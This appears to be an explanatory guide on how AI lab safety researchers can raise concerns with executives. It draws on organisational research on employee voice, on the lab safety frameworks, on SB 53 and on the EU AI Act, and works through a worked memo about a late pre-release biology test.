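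Poor performers might complain more, so the restaurant data alone can't show that challenging the boss caused the low ratings. In the second study, 45 business students and working professionals played a manager and read about an employee who was either challenging or supportive. They rated the challenging employee as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less inclined to adopt that employee's ideas. In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates worked on the supply strategy for a bookstore chain's new music department. Challenging voice again went with lower ratings and less endorsement. None of these participants had to decide whether a product was dangerous, but the pattern held across three quite different settings.

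A safety researcher's request can be hard to classify as one kind of voice. Asking the company to run a test that its safety framework requires is supportive, because it defends an existing policy. But it also disrupts a release plan, which the executive hearing the request may have drawn up. How much speaking up harms the researcher probably depends on whether the executive first notices the defense of the policy or the disruption to the plan.

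Other research has found that speaking up can raise a person's standing. In *Speaking up and moving up* (2019), Weiss and Morrison argued that people who speak up seem confident, competent and helpful to others, which raises their status. This challenged the assumption that voice mainly threatens a person's image. McClean, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Consequences of Voice*, found a narrower benefit in an experiment and a study of all 36 West Point teams in a military skills competition. People who offered ideas for improvement gained status with their peers, which made them more likely to emerge as leaders. People who raised concerns about harmful practices did not gain status, and the gain from offering ideas went to men rather than women.

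Much of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from differences in who is reacting and what the speaker says. Burris measured how people in charge reacted to a challenge, whereas McClean and colleagues measured how peers reacted. A peer loses nothing when someone criticises the boss's plan and may quietly admire the criticism, while the boss may have to defend the plan or abandon it. Reactions also depend on whether the speaker offers a suggestion, which makes them look capable, or a warning, which implies that somebody has made a mistake.

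How a manager responds to a suggestion may also affect the speaker's reputation among coworkers. Nieberle and Fladerer (2025), in *Voice Echoes*, reviewed research on the consequences of voice for speakers, coworkers and managers, and argue that these reactions influence one another. A manager who feels threatened may reject a suggestion, and coworkers who see the rejection may then think less of the person who made it. If the manager endorses the suggestion, they may think more of that person.

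Some of the disagreement probably comes from measurement. Nieberle and Fladerer complain that studies are often vague about who rated the voice and who received it, and that "endorsement" has covered several reactions by managers. Burris, Detert and Romney, in *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (2013), pointed out that earlier work had taken either the employee's or the manager's view of how much the employee spoke up. They examined how disagreement between the two was related to performance ratings and involuntary departures. In safety work, for example, a researcher might remember giving three warnings about a test when the manager remembers two technical questions.

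A safety researcher who warns an executive can't count on gaining status, because the gains are clearest for suggestions made to peers. But the penalties that studies have measured are mostly lower ratings and less support for the idea, which are much milder than dismissal. One poor rating probably won't do lasting harm to someone with a strong record, though it may to someone on a temporary visa or a six-month contract. Legal protection from retaliation varies too much by place and kind of disclosure to include in a quick estimate.

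### Signs a researcher can check

An employee deciding whether to speak up can learn the most from what happened to the last person who raised a similar concern, and what happened to the concern itself. If the person is thriving but the concern went nowhere, speaking up is safe but possibly pointless. If leaders fixed the problem but stopped inviting the person to meetings, they respond to evidence but punish the people who present it, which is a reason to let a group or a senior colleague raise the next concern. The person involved is a much better source than office gossip, because other people tend to know only that somebody objected and later left.

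Past reversals are also good evidence if leaders had to give something up to make them. Many leaders will change the wording of a report, but fewer will postpone a launch, pay for another round of testing or withdraw a feature that customers liked. The researcher should ask what led to the reversal, since a release delayed because the servers weren't ready doesn't show how leaders treat safety evidence.

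It also helps to write down exactly what would resolve the concern and who can grant it. The remedy might be two more weeks with the final model, a share of the computing budget, or one person's signature on a risk report. If three people must all agree, a warm reception from one of them means less than it seems to.

A formal channel for concerns is weaker evidence that leaders will listen than it may seem. Detert and Treviño found that relying heavily on hotlines, ombudspersons and open-door policies may make employees feel less safe, because these imply that speaking up is risky. One employee asked, "Who pays the ombudsman's salary?" It is more useful to know whether anyone has used the channel and got an answer.

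Some signs of whether an executive will listen deserve more weight than others, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that an executive is receptive, meaning the executive would act on good evidence even if that required a sacrifice. The researcher then considers how often receptive and unreceptive executives would each produce a given sign, and revises the estimate with Bayes' rule.

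| What the researcher learns | How often receptive executives do this | How often unreceptive executives do this | Revised chance of being receptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says at a staff meeting that all concerns are welcome | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| Delayed a launch last year because of a test result | 60% | 15% | 63% |
| Delayed a launch, but the last person to object has since left | 60%, then 10% | 15%, then 25% | 41% |

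The welcoming speech barely changes the estimate, because nearly every executive gives one. The costly delay doubles it. The departure lowers it again, but not back to 30%, because people leave AI companies for many reasons. If the researcher learned that the person had left to found a company, the departure would barely lower the estimate. The bottom row assumes that the delay and the departure are independent, which they wouldn't be if the person who left had forced the delay.

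### Misreading the climate

By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *AI employees sound alarm*. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Employees with direct knowledge of the implications said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several at frontier companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

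An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow more security work.

A delay of that kind deserves more weight than a statement of intent because the company has to give something up. But neither reply shows whether staff concerns led to the changes. Executives can take safety seriously on their own initiative and still respond badly to an employee who thinks they have not gone far enough. The employees' remarks also don't show how common their view is.

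"Out of touch" could also describe several different situations. An executive may not have seen the test results, may have seen them and judged the danger smaller, or may agree about the danger but believe that stopping would only let a less careful rival take the lead. New evidence would help most with an executive who hasn't seen the results, and might not change the mind of one who fears the rival. A researcher can often find out which situation applies by asking the executive, or someone who briefs them, what they understand a particular result to mean. The staff who spoke to Mills also disagreed among themselves, with some thinking the control problem was fixable and others wanting companies to stop training new models entirely. An executive who rejects a halt might still accept a longer test.

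It is easy to mistake public candour about risk for openness to dissent. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. The post quoted an essay by the company's chief executive, so in Burris's terms it was supportive voice. Staff there may be able to speak freely, but the post is little evidence of how the company treats someone who tells the chief executive he is wrong.

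Friendship with a manager can also create false confidence. MacMillan (2020) and colleagues studied 214 employees and 55 leaders to find out when people raise warnings and when leaders listen. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships*, they expected employees with strong relationships to speak up more and leaders to be more receptive to them, but "Neither was true." This seems to conflict with the finding by Ashford and colleagues that warm relationships made women more willing to raise gender equity. But people don't always raise the issues they are willing to raise, and a warning may strain a friendship more than a proposal does. A friendly manager may therefore mistakenly believe that employees would have mentioned any serious problem.

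High performers' own treatment may also be a poor guide to how their colleagues would be treated. In the longer of the two restaurant studies, the link between a boss's openness and speaking up was stronger for shift managers whom the boss rated highly. If a star researcher says that people can tell the chief scientist anything, that may be true mainly for star researchers.

People can also be too pessimistic. Detert and Treviño found that much of the fear of senior leaders was a near-automatic deference to authority rather than a response to anything a particular leader had done. A researcher who is afraid of an executive can try to name the incident that caused the fear. If there isn't one, the researcher is probably afraid of the executive's rank. Colleagues also tell more stories about bad outcomes, because a person losing a job over an objection is more memorable than a manager reading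 a memo and quietly moving a deadline.

When the evidence is thin and there is time, the researcher can first raise a smaller but real concern with a clear remedy, such as a missing result in an evaluation report, and see what the manager does about it. An angry or empty response is a warning that the researcher gets at little risk. A good response is less conclusive, because correcting a report takes the manager an afternoon, while holding back a model could make the company lose its lead.

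## Tying the concern to a written obligation

An executive can disagree in good faith with a claim that a model is dangerous, because nobody yet knows what the model will do. If a researcher instead points out that the company promised to run a test before release and hasn't run it, the executive will find it harder to disagree, because both of them can check that in an afternoon.

Citing the promise also means the researcher only has to show that a promised test is missing, not what the test would have found. That makes the unspoken rule against raising a problem without solid data less of an obstacle.

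The researcher first finds the relevant clause in the current version of the document, separates what the company must do from what it may decide, and works out who is responsible. The researcher then shows, with evidence, the gap between what the clause requires and what the company does, and says what would close it and by when.

### Finding the current text

Companies revise these documents so often that memory of them is unreliable. Five versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect between February and July 2026. A researcher who learned the policy in 2025 would remember a list of specific safeguards for each level of capability. Anthropic has since replaced much of that structure with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. It has also made smaller changes that affect employees. Until July, all staff with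 regular clearance were entitled to the fully unredacted report, but under version 3.4 Anthropic promises it only to "at least 200" employees.

OpenAI has two overlapping documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy on severe risks, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, the company was still applying that framework's Critical cybersecurity threshold to a new model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. An employee there should check which text is in force when they raise a concern, and which document a given promise comes from.

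The newest version of the Frontier Safety Framework on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that this was the only version to appear without a press release, so staff could easily have missed it.

The researcher should copy out the clause with its version number, date and any footnotes, because a footnote can contain an exception that determines whether the clause applies.

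### Separating duties from discretion

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a good example of a firm clause: "We conduct a critical capability assessment prior to the first external deployment" of a new frontier model. The assessment measures how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level, the point at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The clause specifies an action and a deadline, so anyone with access to the test records can check whether the company has complied.

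A footnote allows Google DeepMind to skip the assessment for low-risk deployments, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. A public launch still requires the assessment. For later versions of the same model, the company decides whether the changes are large enough to need another one.

By contrast, OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations" and tailors them to the model and its deployment. A researcher who thinks the mitigations are too weak can't use this sentence to show a breach, because the company decides what is appropriate.

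Companies' safety frameworks are often vaguely worded. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and often left it unclear who would make the final decision. Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in such a young field, and they scored the texts before the 2026 revisions.

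"Will", "before" and any number usually mark a duty, while "may", "aim to", "seek to" and "where appropriate" usually mark a choice. But a commitment that uses "will" can still depend on a judgement. For example, Anthropic says it will publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model "that we determine is" significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The duty to publish arises only if the company determines this, so the researcher should first ask whether anyone has assessed it and what they concluded.

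| Company | Firm part | What the company can decide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment | Whether a later version has changed enough to need another assessment | "The appropriate governance function", with no named post |
| OpenAI | Evaluates covered models before deployment and documents why the risks are acceptable | Which mitigations are appropriate | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
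| Anthropic | Publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | Whether a new model is so much more capable that it needs its own analysis | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

The same concern can therefore have a strong basis at one company and a weaker one at another. A researcher at Google DeepMind who finds that a pre-release assessment is late can cite a clause that covers exactly that. At Anthropic, the researcher might have to rely on the latest Risk Report. Anthropic commits either to keep its practices consistent with the safeguards described there or to track and report noteworthy departures. If the company has dropped a safeguard that the last report described, it has to report the change.

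The table also shows why the responsible person can be hard to find. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include receiving reports of noncompliance, but a researcher at Google DeepMind may first have to ask, in writing, who performs the governance function for the model. The responsible person may also lack the means to meet the obligation. If the head of another team controls the staff or computers the test needs, the request should go to both people, or to someone who manages both.

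### Asking for a recorded interpretation

When a clause uses a vague word such as "appropriate", the researcher can ask the decision-maker to write down how they interpret it for this model and why. The request doesn't require anyone to admit a breach, but it makes a named person decide what the word means. Otherwise, everyone might assume that somebody else has already decided.

Existing policies give the request some support. Anthropic lists making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" among its Responsible Scaling Officer's duties. The company says it also now has a way for employees to inquire informally about possible violations (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. A researcher there can ask to see those conditions. For instance,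 if the justification assumes that monitoring catches misuse, and the monitoring team has just found that monitoring fails on long tasks, the researcher has a specific reason to reopen the decision.

A request might read: "I take 'appropriate mitigations' to include a limit on unattended use until monitoring works on long tasks. If you read it differently for this release, could you note your reading and reasons in the release file, and say what result would change your mind?" The researcher proposes an interpretation so that the executive has something specific to accept or reject. If the researcher only asked what the clause means, the executive could easily give an answer as vague as the clause itself.

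Asking for a recorded interpretation can backfire. An executive under pressure may choose the narrowest one, and colleagues may then treat it as settled for the next release. If the decision-maker is inclined to add the safeguard, it's better to ask for that than for an interpretation of the wording. A recorded interpretation is most useful when the company is about to go ahead anyway, because the reasons will be on file if later evidence contradicts them.

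### What gives a clause legal force

Companies wrote the early frameworks as voluntary policies, and Anthropic still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy that way. But since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has made some of these promises enforceable.

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, these are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, review it every year and publish a justification for any material change. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. The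 penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

They must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), the report must include the results of the risk assessments conducted under the framework, any involvement of outside evaluators, and the steps the company took to fulfil the framework. Well before release, a researcher can therefore ask, "What are we going to write about this test in the transparency report?" If the company skips the test, whoever drafts the report has to disclose that, leave it out or misdescribe it, and the last two are likely to concern the company's lawyers.

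The ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If executives have read in a dated memo that a test did not happen, the company will struggle to describe a later claim of full compliance as an honest mistake.

There is some confusion about which companies meet the Act's thresholds for coverage. OpenAI does, and it identifies the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the Act. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that, as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer, and xAI the only other publicly known frontier developer. But Anthropic had already announced in December 2025 that it was publishing a framework to comply with SB 53, and had described itself as a frontier developer. Anthropic knows how much computing power it has used, so its conduct is better evidence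 than a list compiled from public information. Google far exceeds the revenue threshold and its largest models very probably exceed the computing threshold, so its staff should assume the Act applies and ask the legal team which document serves as the company's framework.

SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under that law, which may not be its best-known safety policy. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's requirements in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking a promise in that policy does not automatically breach California law. A researcher should look for a matching clause in the compliance framework before calling it a breach. The same caution applies to a promise that appears only in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Public descriptions of practice, such as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), may not be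 part of a legal framework either, but the ban on misleading statements could still apply to them.

In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and it sets no revenue threshold. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. Signing is voluntary, and departing from the Code isn't automatically a breach of the Act, but the company must then show compliance another way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,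 whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the framework it maintains for the EU, so an employee may find more precise wording inside the company. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI undertakes to draft and carry out a remediation plan if its periodic review finds that it hasn't followed the framework. A researcher who has documented a gap can ask for that plan by name. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code and shows what such a document covers.

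These clauses are less powerful than they might sound. California State Assembly committee staff described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach". A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, and far less for the biggest companies. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. The EU fines are large enough to worry a board, but the legal duties may matter more to a researcher because they give the general counsel and the compliance team a reason to read the memo. SB 53 also protects employees who report violations, which becomes important if leaders do nothing.

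### A hypothetical late test

Suppose a researcher works at a large frontier developer whose framework contains a clause like Google DeepMind's. It is the morning of Monday 5 April, and the company plans to release a new model to the public on Monday 3 May, which leaves 20 working days. The approved test plan includes an expert biology test as part of the required assessment. The test needs two evaluators for 15 working days, but only one is free. The other is working on an image model until Friday 16 April.

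Reviewers need two of the five seemingly spare days to read the results, so the test has to start by Thursday 8 April and end by Wednesday 28 April. The staffing decision is therefore due in three days, even though the release is four weeks away.

| Both evaluators start | Test ends | Review ends | Earliest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 8 April | Wednesday 28 April | Friday 30 April | Monday 3 May |
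| Monday 12 April | Friday 30 April | Tuesday 4 May | Wednesday 5 May |
| Monday 19 April | Friday 7 May | Tuesday 11 May | Wednesday 12 May |

The researcher should check whether the free evaluator could begin the test alone. In this case they couldn't, because one evaluator runs each session while the other grades it. If the 30 person-days of work could be divided evenly, one person could do six days from 5 April, and the test would still end on time if the second joined on Tuesday 13 April.

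The researcher confirms these figures with the person who runs the test, tells their own manager, and sends this to the executive who approves releases and can reassign the second evaluator:

> **Subject: Decision needed by Wednesday on the biology test**
>
> We plan to release the model on 3 May. In section 3.2 of our safety framework (version 2.1, current today), we commit to a capability assessment before a new model's first public release. The test plan you approved on 12 February makes the expert biology test part of that assessment. We have not started it.
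>
> The test takes two evaluators 15 working days, and review takes two more. One evaluator is free, and the other is on the image model until 16 April. To finish before release, both need to start this Thursday, 8 April.
>
> Please choose one of these by the end of Wednesday:
>
> 1. Move the second evaluator to this test on Thursday. The image model's evaluation would slip by about three weeks.
> 2. Leave the second evaluator on the image model, start this test on 19 April, and move the release to 12 May.
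>
> If you think we can release on 3 May without the test, please reply with your reading of section 3.2 and your reasons, so we can keep them with the release file. We will also need to describe the assessment in our transparency report.
>
> I don't know what the test will show. The attached automated tests did not rule out the capability.

In the memo, the researcher doesn't accuse anyone of a violation, because on 5 April the company hasn't missed anything. The researcher also doesn't argue that the model is dangerous, because the executive could reply that the automated results look reassuring, and the discussion would move away from the missing test. The researcher admits not knowing what the test would show, which is the reason for running it.

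Both options have drawbacks, and the memo states them because an executive who learned about the image model's delay from its angry manager would trust the next memo less. The 15-day estimate has to be honest for the same reason. If the executive asks around and hears that the test takes nine days, the researcher loses the argument even though the obligation is real.

Version numbers and dates let the executive verify the claim without a meeting. They also prevent the common reply that the company "has already tested" the model, by identifying the missing test. Whether an executive responds better to an appeal to duty, business risk or ethics is a separate question, on which there is some experimental evidence.

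### Where this approach falls short

A company can respond to a gap between its written commitment and its practice by changing the commitment. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and disclosed that it had completed its most recent evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then clarified how it defined the interval and extended it to six months, explaining that the extra days had produced better tests and that a short interval encouraged rushed ones. That is plausible, and it means that insisting on a deadline may lead a company to run worse tests to meet it. But a researcher who had relied on the three-month rule to raise a concern would have been right about the missed deadline and still been unable to use that rule again.

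The most important promises can change too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the current version, Anthropic promises to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. Even if that argument is right, a researcher raising a concern now has less to cite.

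Amendments at least leave a public record. Changes to Anthropic's policy need the board's approval, and the company publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect. OpenAI publishes material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, with its reasons, within 30 days, so OpenAI could amend a clause, release a model the following week and explain the change afterwards. A researcher who hears that an amendment is coming should ask whether it will apply to the current release, and suggest publishing the reasons first.

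A company can also comply narrowly. In the same 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, the techniques used to get a model to show its full ability. For example, the evaluators had not always prompted the model to reason step by step or counted the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that the risk of seriously underestimating the model was low. Still, a team can finish a test with weak elicitation on time and satisfy the clause, but learn too little. In the hypothetical case, the executive might offer to run the biology test in eight days with half the tasks. The researcher then needs to know which parts of the test could change the release decision, and should put those in writing before agreeing to cut anything.

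A company's written framework may omit the most serious risk. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory, along with its risk tiers for loss of control, except those for AI that improves itself. In some cases, the Frontier Governance Framework does not cover models used only inside the company. Google DeepMind requires a finding that deployment safeguards are adequate before a model that reaches a misuse threshold is released externally, but not before it is used internally. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. A researcher who raises only what the framework covers may spend months pursuing an overdue report and never mention a worse problem.

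Stretching a clause to fit a more serious problem that it doesn't cover usually goes badly, because the executive can win an argument about the wording without discussing the danger. It's better to write two separate messages, one about the obligation and one that openly says no clause covers the more serious problem and explains why the risk matters anyway.

Some concerns rest on a principle that the company has stated but not yet made into a rule. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described its guidelines as initial and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. A researcher worried about such a run could quote the principle and ask what documentation exists, but could not yet say that the company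 had broken a rule. If the concern failed for that reason, the researcher would be well placed to draft the missing rule. They could take the draft to someone who can propose changes to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, such as the Safety Advisory Group or the heads of Preparedness and Safety Systems.

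## Framing the concern so that leaders take it up

An executive can accept that a clause requires a test and still rank it below a dozen other matters. How high it ranks depends partly on framing. The researcher who wrote the hypothetical memo could truthfully say that skipping the late biology test would break a public promise, and that it could bring bad headlines or endanger people who never use the model. The researcher could also say that running the test would let the company launch with better evidence. A busy reader will probably remember only one of these points.

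Most advice on which framing to choose comes from asking managers what they remember doing. A smaller part comes from experiments, whose results don't always match the managers' accounts.

### What managers at one hospital remembered

Much of the practical advice draws on *Moves That Matter* (2001), a study of a single non-profit hospital. Jane Dutton, Susan Ashford and colleagues interviewed 42 managers there about times they had tried, successfully or not, to sell an issue to top management. They collected 82 episodes and catalogued the sellers' "moves", the things they did to win attention.

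Packaging moves are the ways a seller presents an issue. Managers set out their case like a business plan, with figures and expected results. Some raised the issue repeatedly to get senior managers used to it, or broke a large change into small steps. They also tied the issue to something the hospital already valued, such as profitability, market share or its public image, or to another issue that already had top management's attention.

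Involvement moves are choices about whom to bring in, whether superiors, peers, subordinates or outsiders, and whether to approach them through a committee or a private conversation. Process moves are choices about preparation, timing and formality. On the whole, managers described more of these moves in their successful attempts than in their failed ones.

Dutton and colleagues also concluded that sellers need three kinds of knowledge to make the moves well. Relational knowledge is knowing who will care, who will object and who has influence. Normative knowledge is knowing how people in the organisation usually raise issues, such as what data they expect and in what form. Strategic knowledge is understanding the organisation's goals and plans. For the late test, the researcher would need to know that the image model's manager will fight to keep the second evaluator, whether this executive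 reads memos, and what the company hopes to gain by releasing on 3 May.

The catalogue is a good list of things to consider, but it doesn't show that the moves work. Dutton and colleagues rightly describe their findings as managers' "implicit theories" of issue selling. The accounts have the usual weakness of relying on memory, and managers may put more work into issues they already expect to win, in which case the expectation of success led to the moves. Nobody asked the top managers what had persuaded them, and the sellers, who all worked in the same hospital, decided which episodes counted as successes.

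Jennifer Howard-Grenville's *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* (2007) depends less on memory because it combines interviews with observation and documents. It covers six years at a high-tech manufacturer, where a group of employees tried to get environmental considerations into the design of new manufacturing processes. The group's moves changed markedly over that time, partly because members learned from earlier attempts and partly because they gradually built up assets they could draw on. A researcher whose first memo fails may therefore have learned something useful for writing the second, though a release four weeks away may not leave time for many attempts.

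A move can also help the seller in one way and hurt in another. Psych Safety's *Selling Issues to Top Management*, a summary of Dutton and Ashford's 1993 article, says they judged success by both top management's attention and the seller's credibility, which are often in tension. For example, they proposed that telling leaders an issue is their responsibility attracts attention but puts the seller's credibility at risk. They also proposed that bundling an issue with others gives the seller safety in numbers, but makes the message longer and gives the seller less of the credit. These were propositions for others to test, but they still describe a real choice in the late-test memo, which names a decision that only the executive can make and so leaves little room to pass it on.

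### Seven tactics for persuading a boss

Ashford and James Detert based their advice for managers on this research in a 2015 *Harvard Business Review* article. The University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss* lists their seven tactics. The late-test memo follows them only in part.

| Tactic | What Ashford and Detert advise | The late-test memo |
|---|---|---|
| Tailor the pitch | Learn the audience's goals, values and knowledge | Asks for a staffing decision that this executive can make |
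| Frame the issue | Show how it fits the organisation's larger aims, as an opportunity | Presents a commitment instead of an opportunity |
| Manage emotions | Keep passion from turning into anger | Accuses nobody |
| Get the timing right | Wait for the right moment | Can't wait, because the decision is due in three days |
| Involve others | Find allies who add support and knowledge | Uses figures that the person running the test has confirmed |
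| Adhere to norms | Use the kind of data and format that leaders prefer | Gives dates and a version number that the executive can check |
| Suggest solutions | Offer specific fixes with the problem | Offers two options and states the drawback of each |

Ashford said their research showed that "managers who use these tactics have greater success than those who don't". The claim rests on a survey of people's own accounts of trying to sell ideas, so it has much the same weakness as the hospital study. A well-liked manager with a cheap idea may find it easy both to recruit allies and to win approval. The tactics also suit someone who wants permission to improve something. A safety researcher often wants the company to give something up, so the advice on opportunities, timing and solutions needs some changes in those cases.

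### Business case or moral appeal

Employees who care about an issue for moral reasons often keep those reasons from their superiors. Sonenshein (2006) showed this experimentally in *Crafting social issues at work*. In the experiment, as described by the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007), MBA students chose a social issue that mattered to them and privately gave their reasons for caring about it. They then made the case publicly, using more economic and less moral language than they had in private. This shift was larger when they addressed someone of higher status or someone less interested in social responsibility.

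Senior people also make a business case for moral concerns. Mayer (2016), in *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?*, quotes Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, who opposed an Indiana law that critics said allowed discrimination against gay people. Benioff said he had deliberately made a business case because "I'm not a pastor or politician or a civil-rights leader".

Sonenshein concluded that people can bring about change, even in inhospitable places, by discussing social issues in terms of their audience's concerns. However, the experiment measured what people said, not whether anyone acted on it. It is strong evidence that employees believe in the business case, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

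In *The money or the morals?* (2019), Mayer, Ashford and colleagues used three field surveys and an experiment to study what happened when employees tried to get management to act on social issues such as poverty or the environment. They concluded that moral language influenced managers most, especially when employees tied it to the organisation's values or mission.

The surveys support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money* describes one survey of 141 working adults, almost half of whom had raised a social issue with management. They reported most success when they had made a moral argument and linked it to the company's mission. In another survey, of 88 pairs of employees and managers, the employees reported how they had argued, and the managers rated how persuasive they had been and whether the organisation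 had then supported the issue. Moral language that fitted the mission was again associated with more support, while economic language or moral language alone was less effective.

Asking managers for their own ratings is a clear improvement on asking only the seller. Still, employees chose for themselves which kind of language to use. An employee who knows that the boss cares about clean water will feel freer to talk about right and wrong, and that boss is more likely to say yes whichever language the employee uses.

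The experiment avoids this problem, and its results were less favourable to moral language. The researchers asked 170 adults to imagine supervising staff at a manufacturing company, where an employee proposed a green technology. Participants read economic and moral arguments for it, and the economic ones did better. Mayer suggested that participants may have answered as they thought managers ought to, by focusing on profit. That is possible, since people playing a manager have only a stereotype to go on, but the economic argument may also have been the better one for buying factory equipment. The published abstract presents the experiment as support for the hypothesis, which was about combining moral language with the organisation's values. Linking the moral argument to those values may therefore have made it more persuasive, though still less persuasive than the economic one.

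In an early summary of five studies, Mayer reported that making the business case had no effect, making the moral case helped in some of the studies, and a moral case that fitted the organisation's mission worked best. The chart for that last result covers only 5 to 6 on the rating scale, so the difference is less than one point. Framing probably helps somewhat, but it is unlikely to persuade an executive who has strong reasons to refuse.

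Fit with the company's values seems to matter because a moral argument without it can sound like a private cause. Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* gives the example of a campaign for clean drinking water, which managers at a water utility would join more readily than managers at a paper mill. Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, describes an objection based on personal values instead. Francine, a user-experience worker at a large software company, and a colleague objected to helping a client involved in harming migrant families, and drafted a letter about how the work violated their personal values. Francine's own manager was supportive, but a chief officer's answer was basically "do your job". The officer worried that anyone might then refuse work over personal values. Management hired an outside contractor to help the client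 instead.

That was one worker's account, and a letter based on company values might also have failed if the client paid enough. But the officer's objection shows that the source of a value matters, because a company can treat a personal value as a request for an exemption, while a value it has announced publicly applies to the executive too.

AI companies are unusual in that the danger of their product is close to the centre of their stated missions. A safety researcher can therefore present a concern as part of the company's mission. But executives who fear a less careful rival can use the same mission to argue for a fast release. Quoting a specific promise the company made in pursuit of its mission leaves less room for that debate than quoting the mission itself.

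Mayer and colleagues found that mission-based moral language worked by making managers expect to feel guilty if they did nothing, not by inspiring them to do good. If this holds at AI companies, a stirring paragraph about humanity's future will do less than a reminder of something the executive would regret. In the late-test memo, that reminder could be one sentence: "We promised this test because a capability we miss could kill people who never used the model." This ties the moral reason to the company's promise and is short enough not to sound like a sermon.

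Which argument works best also depends on the listener. Mayer's studies of diversity statements found that the business case for diversity worked better on white men, and the moral case on women and members of minorities. A University of Groningen summary of a 2026 meta-analysis by Xu and colleagues reports that moral appeals affect behaviour, especially when combined with social norms and negative framing. Xu also suggests, as a matter for further research, that moralising about a polarised issue may make people feel that their identity is under attack. If staff have already split into camps over the pace of development, an executive could hear "this is wrong" as a statement of which camp the researcher belongs to. With such an executive, it's safer to leave out the added sentence and rely on the commitment.

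### Recasting an ethical concern as a business risk

Technology workers often describe an ethical concern as a reputational or financial risk instead of making a moral argument. Wong studied this in *Tactics of Soft Resistance* (2021) by interviewing user-experience professionals at large American technology companies and observing their meetups. Part of the professionals' work was to make social values visible and relevant to colleagues with other priorities. Wong called their resistance "soft" because they tried to change their companies using the industry's own ways of talking and reasoning.

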